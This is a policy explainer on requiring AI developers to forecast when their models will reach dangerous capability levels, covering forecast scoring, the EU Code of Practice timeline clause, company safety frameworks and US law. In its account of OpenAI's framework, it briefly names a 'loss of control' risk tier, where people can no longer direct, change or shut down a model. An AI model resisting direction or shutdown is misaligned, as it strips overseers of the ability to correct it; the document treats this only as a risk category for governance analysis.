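# Requiring AI developers to forecast capabilities and risk timelines: the case for and against

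## What a forecast requirement asks for

A forecast requirement is a legal or quasi-legal duty on AI developers to estimate when their future models will be able to do specified dangerous things, and to report those estimates to a regulator or the public. For example, a company might have to say when it expects to have a model that can break into a hospital's computer network without human help. The European Union's voluntary code for the most capable models already includes one version of this requirement. Governments elsewhere could copy that version, make it stricter, or rely on other tools.

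A government might require forecasts because safeguards against a dangerous model can take months or years to build, while models change within months. A company has to harden its data centres and vet its staff, and a government has to recruit testers and prepare its police and cyber agencies. The UK's AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that recent progress had outpaced several of the practices companies and governments use to manage risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development. A regulator that waits for a finished model to fail a test may start work on a safeguard after the danger has arrived.

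Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, points out that a company planning a large training run (the long computation that produces a model) already knows when, where and with how much computing power it will train, and ought to have a prediction of what the model will be able to do. Belfield says that until recently, governments first heard about a powerful new model from the company's blog. A forecast requirement would make companies share some of what they know, giving people lead time, which is the time between a warning and the event when they can build safeguards.

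### What counts as a forecast

A capability forecast gives the probability that an AI model will be able to do a specified thing by a certain date. An example is "We see a 50% chance of having a model that can take over a simulated company network by December 2027." If a forecast leaves out the event, the date or the probability, nobody can check it afterwards.

Companies and regulators also deal in evaluations, scenarios, targets and risk estimates, and it is easy to mistake one of these for a forecast.

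An evaluation tests what a model can do now. Forecasters need past measurements to estimate a trend, so they rely on evaluations and inherit the evaluators' assumptions. *Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on AI regulation, identifies several that matter for both judging existing models and forecasting future ones: that the evaluators have thought of the right threats, that the test task is a good proxy for the real one, and that the evaluators have drawn out everything the model can do. If they miss half of a model's hacking ability this year, next year's forecast will start from a baseline that is too low.

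A scenario is an account of what might happen, usually with no probability attached. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026), for instance, proposes that ministries, courts and regulators design their rules to stay usable whether AI progress slows, continues at roughly its current rate or speeds up substantially. Such scenarios can be useful even if they never come true, because officials use them to find weak points in a plan.

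A target, such as "We will train a model with ten times the computing power next spring," differs from a forecast because it describes an intention, which the company can drop. A forecaster has to adjust it for possible delays, failed training runs, and the chance that the model turns out better or worse than its engineers hoped.

A risk estimate gives the probability and severity of harm. A model might pass a hacking test and harm nobody, because the company keeps it in the laboratory or because defenders have used it to repair the weak points first. A less capable model might do great damage once criminals get a copy. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the relevant part of the EU code, puts timeline estimates, scenarios, evaluations and risk estimates in separate provisions. In public debate people often merge them under the phrase "risk timeline", which can mean the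 date when a model reaches a preset danger level or the date when a given harm becomes likely, and those dates can be years apart.

### The choices that make up a mandate

Forecast requirements can differ greatly depending on what the developer has to forecast. A benchmark score is easy to check because a benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, but it may be a poor guide to what a model can do in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, warns that a model with 90% accuracy on a programming benchmark may still be unable to build working software. The public cares about harms, such as a successful attack on a power grid, but these depend on attackers, defenders and luck as well as on the model. A danger level falls between a benchmark score and a harm. It is a measurable level of capability chosen in advance because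 it bears on whether a risk is acceptable. The EU code's term for it is a systemic risk tier, and each developer sets its own.

Forecast dates can differ by decades depending on what developers are asked to forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, cites a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires firms to put the machines to work, was 2116. Rewording a question without changing the definition shifted estimates by ten to fifteen years. If a law told developers to forecast "dangerous AI" and let them choose the definition and wording, nobody could compare their forecasts.

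A mandate must also specify who makes the forecast. The developer knows its own plans, budget and unreleased results, but it also has a stake in the forecast. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. A regulator could ask for both a developer forecast and an independent one, or for an aggregate forecast, which combines the estimates of several forecasters.

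A forecast has to look further ahead than the time the slowest safeguard takes, or it comes too late to use. But uncertainty compounds as the horizon lengthens. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements in algorithms let developers reach the same language-model performance with about three times less computing power each year, though the data are consistent with any rate from two to six. The high and low cases differ by a factor of 3 after one year and a factor of 27 after three, when the total gain could be anywhere from 8-fold to 216-fold. A developer's private knowledge helps most with the next training run. Beyond that, the developer increasingly relies on trends that outsiders can follow too. This growing uncertainty also makes updates important, and Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the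 late 2020s.

A forecast can be a single date, a range or a full probability distribution, with or without reasons. *Declare and Justify* proposes that regulators require developers to state and defend their assumptions. A forecast can also be conditional, and Sarma and colleagues favour this form because officials need to know how their own decisions would change the outcome. For example, a developer might forecast that it will reach a given level by 2028 if it doubles its computing power and by 2030 if it does not. This gives a government more information than one date that averages over both cases.

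Publishing forecasts would help schools, job centres and security teams prepare, but rivals might use them to infer release dates and costs. Belfield suggests that companies publish some information and give the more sensitive parts only to trusted bodies such as their home governments. A government that receives the full set can also check the figures against each other. Model performance follows known statistical regularities called scaling laws, so the reported training time, computing power and quantity of data should roughly match the expected capability. Officials would have reason to question a company that reports an enormous training run but predicts a weak model.

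Finally, the law has to specify what follows from a forecast. The forecast may serve only as information, or it may trigger a duty. For example, a developer that sees more than a 20% chance of reaching a danger level within the year might have to show the regulator its planned safeguards. The law also needs a rule for errors. It makes more sense to penalise a missing or unreasoned forecast than an unlucky one. If the regulator fined a developer whenever a capability arrived before the median date in its forecast, even a good forecaster would be fined about half the time, because half of all events should arrive before the median.

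### A usable forecast

Take an invented developer that sends a forecast to its regulator on 1 January 2027. The event is the first time that one of its models reaches "cyber level 3", which the developer defines as taking full control of a simulated company network of 200 machines, without human help, in at least 10 of 20 attempts. For the date of that event it gives three percentiles:

- 10th percentile: 1 May 2027
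- 50th percentile: 1 December 2027
- 90th percentile: 1 June 2029

The developer gives the event a 10% chance of happening by the start of May, a 50% chance by the start of December, and a 10% chance of happening after June 2029 or never.

The spread of a forecast matters more than its median. If the main safeguard takes nine months to build and the developer starts in March 2027 to finish by the median date, it has a 50% chance of being late. To hold that chance to 10%, it would have had to start in August 2026, five months before it made the forecast. A forecast of "late 2027" alone would not have revealed this problem.

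The forecast still needs a resolution rule, set in advance, for deciding whether and when the event has happened. Under one possible rule, an outside laboratory makes the 20 attempts every quarter on the developer's most capable model, released or not, with the safety filters off and up to $5,000 of computing per attempt. The date of the first passing test counts as the date of the event. If the test network leaks into training data, the laboratory builds a new one of equal difficulty. If no model has passed by June 2032, the forecast resolves as "did not happen".

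Each clause prevents a later dispute. Without "released or not", the developer could reach the level with a model it kept in-house and still report that it had not. With the filters on, the laboratory would measure the model's refusals instead of its skill. Many models also do better with more computing per attempt, so the result would be open to dispute if the rule set no computing budget. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), a paper sceptical of prediction, warns that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or over whether a model has crossed it, can block coordinated action. A resolution rule can settle most disputes about whether a model has crossed the threshold, but it cannot show that cyber level 3 was the right threshold to choose.

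### Scoring forecasts

Suppose the developer's full distribution puts a 70% chance on reaching the level by 1 June 2028. The usual way to grade such a statement is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. If the developer reaches the level in time, its 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09; otherwise it scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, which is a useful baseline.

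The Brier score, where lower is better, is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes. If it believes *q* and states *p*, its expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which equals *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when *p* equals *q*. A developer that believes 70% and states 70% expects a score of 0.21. If it states 30% to look harmless, it expects 0.37. If the score were instead the absolute difference between probability and outcome, the same developer would expect 0.42 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%, so the rule would reward exaggeration. Even a proper rule encourages honesty only to the extent that the forecaster cares about the score, and a company may care more about how the regulator uses its forecast.

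Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about seven in ten of them occur. For percentile forecasts like the one above, about eight in ten dates should fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles. Calibration alone has limited value, because a forecaster can achieve it by repeating the long-run average every time. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones.

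A single forecast is hard to judge by its outcome. If the developer gave an event a 70% chance and it did not happen, the forecast may have been wrong, or this may have been one of the three cases in ten in which the forecast allowed for that result. If 70% is the correct probability and a rival forecaster says 40%, the rival still has a 30% chance of getting the better Brier score on one event, by luck. That chance falls to about 15% over 10 independent events like this one, and to about 1% over 50.

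Researchers who work with small models can reach such numbers. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes forecasts of when small language models would acquire a particular ability during training, using a criterion fixed in advance. The event fell inside the predicted interval in 39 of 40 cases across four evaluations, and the full version of the warning signal raised no false alarms in 33 runs designed to trigger them. The paper does not claim that the method carries over to the largest models, and a frontier developer could hardly copy the design, because it makes few large training runs and cannot repeat them forty times. A frontier developer's forecasts are also far from independent. Predictions about hacking, biology and automated research may all depend on the same next model, so one surprise in training can make them all wrong. Sarma and colleagues count the shortage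 of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. A regulator could build up a record faster by adding many short-range questions, such as next quarter's test results, though skill at those may not carry over to rarer and more dangerous events.

### Where supporters and opponents part

Accuracy is the most basic of the four questions that divide them. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* stresses that expert timelines differ by orders of magnitude and that capabilities can appear abruptly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda that calls for forecasts to predict when governments need to intervene, acknowledges that it is unclear whether detectable precursors will always come before dangerous capabilities. Sarma and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful and think trends in computing power and investment have real predictive value.

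Even if capability dates were accurate, supporters and opponents could disagree about whether they would help a regulator assess risk. A supporter can argue that a harm often requires a particular capability, so the capability's date shows when protection has to be ready. An opponent can reply that whether anyone gets hurt depends on access, safeguards and the state of defences, which a capability date leaves out.

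The two sides also differ on whether a company would report what it believes once a regulator can act on the answer.

Views differ on how forecasts affect the rest of risk management. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* criticises "predict-then-act" planning and would have states test which of their response capacities would work across many possible futures. Supporters expect a dated warning to make companies and governments start work earlier. Sarma and colleagues take a middle position. They would keep the forecasts and have planners use them to choose which futures to prepare for, without basing the whole plan on a single date.

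## What existing rules and company policies require

The closest thing to a forecast mandate in force today is one clause in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. AI companies can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The independent experts whom the European Commission appointed to lead the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to 5 to 15 companies.

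Each company that signs the chapter must adopt a safety framework, a document that sets out its danger levels, tests and safeguards. The forecast goes into that document.

### The timeline clause

Measure 1.1(2)(c) of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* covers every risk for which a company has defined systemic risk tiers. For each of these risks, the company estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and on forecasts made with other companies. It has to justify the estimate and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind it.

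The company forecasts when it will "have" the model, so a model it keeps in-house counts. It forecasts only its own models, so a company behind the leaders can truthfully give a late date even when a rival is about to reach the same tier. It also only has to forecast the next tier. A company at tier 1 that expects to reach tier 2 in March and tier 3 in October can report only the March date.

The company also sets its own tiers. Under Measure 4.1, at least one must be a tier its current model hasn't reached, so a company whose model reaches the top tier has to define a new one. But the Code doesn't specify how far apart the tiers must be, so companies can define them very differently. In a sample framework by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, a model reaches one hacking tier when it can solve, half of the time, problems that would take a median human expert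 eight hours. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's top hacking tier is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Two companies with equally good models could honestly report dates years apart if each used a different one of these definitions.

The hypothetical developer that forecast "cyber level 3" would satisfy the clause if it added reasons to its three percentiles. A developer that wrote "between May 2027 and June 2029" and explained why would probably satisfy it too, but nobody could score that forecast because it gives no probability. The clause does not require either developer to state a resolution rule or report how its earlier estimates turned out.

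### METR's sample and the change since the third draft

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a careful answer might look like. METR wrote it from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer and left blanks for real developers to fill in. For each risk, the developer completes a sentence giving the probability that it will exceed its current highest tier within a certain number of months. It then fills in:

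- the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the date
- the justification
- the underlying assumptions
- the factors that make the estimate uncertain

The hypothetical developer, which sees a 70% chance of reaching its level by June 2028, would write "70% within 17 months" and percentiles of 4, 11 and 29 months. Officials can check these entries against each other. Seventeen months is between the 50th percentile (11 months) and the 90th (29 months), so the stated probability must be between 50% and 90%. If the developer had written "95% within 17 months", officials would know that at least one entry was wrong.

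METR's sample document includes blanks for probabilities, which the Code lets a company leave out. It has no blank for how to decide whether a forecast came true or for the developer's record on earlier forecasts, and METR supplies no numbers. METR offers the document as an illustration of how a company might comply, and says it does not consider the sample state of the art or enough to reduce risks to an acceptable level.

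The Code went through three public drafts, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, before the Commission published the final text in July 2025. An earlier version of the sample, which METR based on the third draft, gives indirect evidence of how the forecasting clause changed between that draft and the final text. The two versions of the sample have almost the same blanks, but in the earlier one the developer estimates when its models will reach the "unacceptable" tier, where the risk would be unacceptable without adequate safeguards. In the later one, as in the final Code, the developer estimates when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far.

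A company with several tiers gives an earlier warning under the final wording, because it has to forecast each tier as it approaches. But if the next tier is a minor one, the company can satisfy the clause without estimating the most important date, when its models will become too dangerous to use without strong protection.

In the earlier version, METR also outlined how a developer could improve its forecasts by running experiments on how abilities grow with model size and computing power, comparing successive generations of models, and questioning experts in a structured way. METR dropped this plan from the August 2025 version.

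### Clauses that feed the estimate or use it

A company can use other work it does under the Code for its estimate. Under Measure 3.1, it gathers information about each risk from sources other than the model itself. The measure gives forecasts of trends in algorithmic efficiency, computing power, data and energy as one example of how to do this, but a company could rely on literature reviews and expert interviews instead.

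Measure 3.5 is more closely tied to the timeline clause. It requires the company to use "best efforts" after releasing a model to collect information relevant to its timeline estimates. Users sometimes find abilities that testers missed. If the company discovers a month after release that criminals are using its model to write a new kind of malware, the model may be closer to the next tier than the tests suggested, and the company should move its estimate earlier.

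Measure 1.3 requires the company to keep its framework up to date, including the timeline estimates. The company must review the framework at least every 12 months after putting a model on the market, and sooner if it has reason to believe the framework is no longer adequate. In the review, it considers how it expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why. If the invented developer moved its median from December 2027 to June 2027, the changelog should show this. After a few years, officials could use these logs to compile a forecasting record, which the Code does not directly request.

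Officials also get a shorter-range view from the Model Report, which the company prepares before releasing a model. Measure 7.3(4) calls for a high-level description of how the company intends to develop the model further over the next six months, how later models may differ in their capabilities, and which new safeguards it plans to add. The company does not have to attach probabilities, but officials can compare the report with the timeline estimate. If a company gives 2029 as the date for its next cyber tier and also plans to spend the next six months training a model to find software flaws, officials have reason to ask whether the two are consistent.

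The estimate mainly helps the company prepare safeguards. Under Measure 1.1(2)(b), the company describes in broad terms the safeguards it would need at each tier, so the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, receives a list of safeguards and a date. Under Measure 6.1, the company decides which kinds of attacker its security must stop, taking into account its models' current and expected capabilities. The company must finish some of this work long before release. In METR's sample, the developer needs security that can prevent most malicious attackers from stealing the model before it develops a model at the cyber tier.

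Measure 4.1 requires a company to add a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to account for uncertainties such as capability gains after the test and the historical accuracy of similar assessments, so a company that has repeatedly underestimated its models should leave more room for error. There is no formula for this, however, and the text refers to the accuracy of risk assessments in general, so a company could argue that its record of predicting dates is irrelevant.

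Forecasting has the most direct consequences under Measure 4.2, which requires a company to act if the risks from a model are unacceptable or if it can reasonably foresee that they soon will be. The company may have to restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment before continuing.

But Measure 4.2 applies to a particular model, while the timeline estimate may concern a model that nobody has begun to build. According to Commission guidelines that METR quotes, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training. If the invented developer sees a 50% chance of reaching its next tier within 11 months but has not started training the model that would get there, Measure 4.2 does not require it to act on that estimate. Once training starts, the developer must act if it can foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable, for example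 because the safeguards will be late. The Code does not define "soon", so a developer and the AI Office could disagree about whether 11 months qualifies.

### How far the clause binds

Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 55 of the AI Act binds every provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk. Providers must test the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The article does not require them to estimate dates. A company that refuses to sign the Code, as Meta did, must show by other means that it meets the article's requirements, and it could try to do so without estimating timelines.

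The clause commits companies that have signed the Code to include the estimates in their frameworks and to justify them, since it uses "will" for both. It uses "may" for the format, which companies can choose. A signatory that left out the estimates would fall short of the Code, and the AI Office could take this into account when judging whether the company complies with the Act.

That would not automatically make the omission illegal. The Code's statement of objectives says that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. By similar reasoning, a missing estimate would not be conclusive evidence of a breach. To penalise the company under Article 55, the Commission would probably have to argue that, without the estimate, the company had failed to assess or mitigate a systemic risk properly.

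Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate models, require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company that gives incorrect or misleading information in reply to a formal request. A company that made up a forecast date would therefore run a clearer legal risk if the Commission had formally requested the forecast. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

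Companies have some protection if an honest forecast turns out to be wrong. Under recital (d) of the Code, the AI Office should treat information about future developments and business activities as subject to change, and it must respect the Act's confidentiality rules. A recital guides how a text is read and does not create a separate duty, but this one makes it hard to treat a forecast as a promise. If the invented developer reached its next tier in June 2027, six months before its median date, the early arrival alone would not put it in breach. The recital would help much less if the developer's staff had known since February that June was likely and left the old estimate in place, because Measure 1.3 requires the developer to keep its framework current.

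The AI Office also needs people who can judge the estimates it receives. In July 2025 the experts who had led the drafting warned that nobody there had the job of following frontier AI developments and working out what they meant for the Office. They recommended a foresight unit staffed by people with strong technical records. They also worried about the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk, 10^25 computing operations in training, because estimates suggested that hundreds of models could pass it within a few years. If the threshold stayed there, officials might have to read forecasts from many companies whose models were well behind the most capable ones.

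### What signatories have published

The AI Office sees more than the public does. A signatory has to confirm its framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, and give the Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. The Office should therefore have the timeline estimates about a week before release at the latest. Signatories have to publish only a summary, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so a company can leave its estimates out of the public version and still comply.

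On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary for the EU. It defines three tiers each for hacking, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. It gives no date, range or probability for reaching any of these tiers. It also doesn't identify the tier that OpenAI's current models have reached, so outsiders cannot tell from it which event a forecast would be about.

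For harmful manipulation, such as election interference, OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and gives no table of tiers. The timeline clause requires forecasts only for risks that have tiers. Under Measure 4.1, a company can use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable, but not for the four risks that the Code singles out for mandatory assessment, which include harmful manipulation. OpenAI may have given the AI Office tiers and dates that it left out of the summary.

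OpenAI's summary also shows why it can be hard to decide when a forecast has come true. The company says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold, even without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. This is a sensible way to choose safeguards, but if such a decision counts as reaching the tier, the date depends on the company's caution as well as the model's abilities. A forecaster who predicted the model's abilities correctly could then get the date wrong because the company had become more cautious.

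Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with California's law and what it calls "other regulatory requirements". According to its announcement, the framework covers the risks, the tiers, the safeguards for each, the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the response to safety incidents. This list does not include timeline estimates, but it may not be complete.

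Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral also signed the Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which is enough to bring it under the timeline clause. Any of these companies may have made an estimate without publishing a date. But outside forecasters cannot check an unpublished estimate or learn from its errors, and a city or hospital cannot use it to plan.

### American law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they define and assess the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they apply safeguards. They must review the framework every year and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law does not require them to estimate when a future model will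 cross a threshold.

SB 53 and the EU Code both require developers to describe danger levels and what they will do about them, and OpenAI uses the same document for both. Californian officials can ask whether a model has reached one of these levels and what protects the public if it has. Under the Code, European officials should also receive the company's estimate of when it will reach the next level. Every year from 2027, California asks its Department of Technology to review how AI has changed and recommend updates to the law's definitions, but developers do not have to supply dates for this review.

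New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version required large developers to write a safety and security protocol, review it every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It did not require a dated capability forecast. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

In the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, Congress directed the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee. Its work includes analysing where advanced AI is heading, including technologies that could lead to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. This assigns forecasting to the government rather than to developers. The committee can consider the whole field, including foreign competitors, but this task does not require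 companies to tell it when their next models will reach a given level.

### Forecasting promises in company policies

Some companies promised to forecast risks before any law or code required it. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI said it would forecast how risks would develop so that it would have lead time for safety and security measures. Gaining lead time is also the main reason for the EU's timeline clause. OpenAI did not commit to a format or schedule for its forecasts, or to publishing them, so outsiders could not easily check whether it was keeping its promise.

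In the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, the main duties depend on the level a model has reached. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it also needs safeguards during development. These are if-then commitments, promises to apply a safeguard once a model shows a capability, whatever the date. OpenAI could keep them without publishing a forecast, but a safeguard required during development is hard to build on time unless someone at the company has predicted when it will be needed. OpenAI (2026) still describes this policy as the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks, with the Frontier Governance Framework applying relevant parts of it for legal purposes.

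Anthropic made a narrower promise in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its staff would informally forecast whether further training and better ways of drawing out a model's abilities would improve test results before the next full round of testing. Anthropic used these forecasts to judge whether a model was unlikely to reach a danger threshold without surprising advances after its main training. Such a forecast covers only the gap between two rounds of tests. The company can use it to judge whether its present safeguards will hold for the next few months, but it gives little warning that a safeguard that takes two years to build will be needed.

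Anthropic has since restructured the policy. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, has chapters on recommendations for the industry, a Frontier Safety Roadmap, Risk Reports and governance, but no chapter or listed subsection devoted to forecasting. Anthropic may still have kept its earlier promise, because its staff could make such forecasts while preparing a Risk Report.

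The dates in the roadmap are targets for Anthropic's own safety work. In 2026, Anthropic moved one of them from 15 May to 30 September. Outsiders can use these targets to see when a safeguard should be ready, but they would also need a capability forecast to know whether that is soon enough. A safeguard due on 30 September would be late if the model that needs it arrived in August. Anthropic redacts parts of the public roadmap to protect intellectual property and avoid helping attackers, but its full-time employees and board can see the whole document.

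Google DeepMind relied more on frequent testing. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, it aimed to test its models each time their effective computing power grew sixfold and after every three months of further training. Effective computing power counts improvements in algorithms as well as added hardware. The tests were meant to warn the company before a model reached a critical level. For this to work, the company has to judge how much a model could improve between tests, which is a kind of forecast, although it needs no calendar date. Google DeepMind had reached version 3.0 of the framework by 22 September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares company policies with the EU Code.

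It is hard to tell whether companies keep promises like these. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve developers, describes many of their commitments as too vague for outsiders to predict what a company will do or check whether it has done it. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median. The assessment also found that missing changelogs made it harder to notice when a company had weakened a commitment. Signatories of the Code now have to keep a changelog for their EU frameworks and send every update to the AI Office, so officials there could notice if a company dropped a timeline estimate. The public could miss the change because the published summary may never have included the estimate.

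## The case for requiring developers to forecast

Companies that sign the EU Code must estimate when their models will reach the next danger level. Most arguments for extending that duty to every leading developer come from people who wanted something broader, such as more government insight into AI companies or stricter rules for safety claims. Some of these arguments support requiring a dated forecast, but others would apply equally well if companies disclosed their plans and test results without a date.

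### Time to build safeguards

A test can show that a model is dangerous only once the model exists, so supporters want forecasts to give developers time to prepare safeguards. OpenAI wanted forecasts for this reason in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. In a statement published by US Senator Chuck Schumer's office, Aleksander Madry of OpenAI said the company would forecast risks "so that we can develop safety and security mitigations ahead of time". A company that used METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for company policies, would also need lead time, because it would promise to adopt robust safeguards before its models develop hazardous capabilities.

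*The Closing Window* (2026) applies this reasoning to governments, arguing that they need to know when to restrain AI development before anyone builds a catastrophically dangerous system. It says they should know even earlier, before developers build models that could automate AI research, because officials would need to monitor how people run such models.

Laws take longer to put in place than most safeguards. Brundage and Ball recall in *On the EU AI Code of Practice* that when the European Commission began drafting the AI Act in 2021, "AI" mostly meant narrow systems, such as cameras that check products in factories. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) note in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that early drafts left out foundation models. These are the large general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. The Commission could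 not enforce the Act's rules on these models until August 2026. A law that takes five years needs a forecast covering at least five years, and a developer's private knowledge rarely extends that far.

Even if developers correctly forecast a distant capability, they may not know which safeguards to build for it. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), developers can set danger levels for current and near-future models but struggle to anticipate the right safeguards for capabilities far beyond today's. The lead-time argument is therefore strongest for safeguards that engineers already know how to build but that take months or a year or two to finish.

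### When to start

The lead-time argument does not need an exact date. Suppose a safeguard takes L months to build. A developer that starts a month earlier finishes a month earlier, and the extra month of protection is useful only if the model has reached the danger level by then, about L months from now. So the developer should start now when

P(model reaches the danger level within L months) × harm of a month without the safeguard > cost of starting a month earlier

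Dividing the cost by the harm gives a break-even probability. The developer should start if its forecast puts the chance above that figure.

The invented developer from earlier saw a 10% chance of reaching cyber level 3 within 4 months and a 50% chance within 11. Its chance of getting there within nine months must therefore lie between 10% and 50%. The table applies the rule to three projects that each take nine months, with invented costs:

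| Project | Cost of starting a month earlier | Harm of a month without it | Break-even probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More security staff | €2 million | €100 million | 2% | Start now |
| Isolated data centre | €30 million | €100 million | 30% | The forecast does not settle it |
| New computer network for the whole company | €60 million | €100 million | 60% | Wait |

The developer's forecast is very uncertain, with 25 months between its 10th and 90th percentiles, but it still settles two of the three decisions. The developer should hire the security staff even if the true chance is only 5%, so arguing over whether the median belongs in 2027 or 2028 would waste time.

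The decision about the data centre is harder. A straight line between the two percentiles puts the nine-month probability at about 39%, which favours starting. A second forecaster who puts it at 20% would wait, and both might have good reasons, so a more accurate forecast would be worth paying for. But the disagreement could also be about the harm, which a better forecast of the date would not resolve. If a month without the data centre would cost €300 million, the break-even probability falls to 10% and the developer should start, whereas at €50 million it rises to 60% and the developer should wait.

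In a law review article, Noam Kolt argues that cost-benefit analysis of AI rules should put more weight on worst-case outcomes. In this calculation, that means using a higher figure for harm and hiring security staff earlier. He also argues that AI companies are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harms they cause. Suppose the developer would bear only €5 million of the €100 million monthly harm. It would break even on hiring security staff at a probability of 40%, while the public would break even at 2%. At any probability between those figures, waiting saves the company money and leaves everyone else worse off. This is a reason to let a regulator see the forecast, although the regulator would also need the power to make the company start hiring.

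The rule needs a probability for a particular number of months, so a range of dates alone isn't enough. It also works only for dangers that somebody has already identified, and Kolt concedes that nobody can reliably forecast "unknown unknowns".

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argue that regulators should assume the next generation of models could have dangerous capabilities, because nobody can reliably predict which models will. This assumption doesn't require a forecast, and it may be enough for a safeguard that takes six months to put in place. But it doesn't help officials with a safeguard that takes two years, because they would need to know what the generation after next might do.

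### What developers know and officials do not

A developer knows its plans, its budget, and how its smaller models improved as it added computing power. Kolt and colleagues describe how governments have less information than industry, and propose a reporting scheme to narrow the gap. Developers would tell only governments about current and upcoming training runs, including the model's design, computing power, data and training methods. They would report test results, incidents, near misses and safeguards to governments, other participating developers and independent experts.

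For hacking, the government-only list includes the training hardware, the locations of the data centres and whether the company intends the model for offensive operations. For biology, it includes all the biological data used in training. An official who learned that a company was adding thousands of virology protocols to its training data would have a hint about the next model before anyone could test it.

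Anderljung and colleagues list several ways for a regulator to get such information: companies can volunteer it, the law can require them to report it, auditors can collect it, and whistleblowers can supply it under legal protection. *The Closing Window* favours mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles. It warns that without this visibility, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

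The United States tried a limited version of this in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to report on their training activities if a model used more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if they trained it mainly on genetic sequences. But according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), the order did not require companies to run specific tests or report particular capabilities while it was in effect.

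These proposals mostly ask for facts about plans, hardware and tests. Officials could use these facts to make their own forecasts, and *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) recommends that regulators build up the staff to do so. It also predicts that much of the most advanced testing will always happen inside the companies. An official who knows that a training run will use five times more computing power still has to work out how this will affect the model's hacking ability, and the engineers who ran the smaller experiments are best placed to judge that. A forecast requirement makes the company work out the answer and disclose it.

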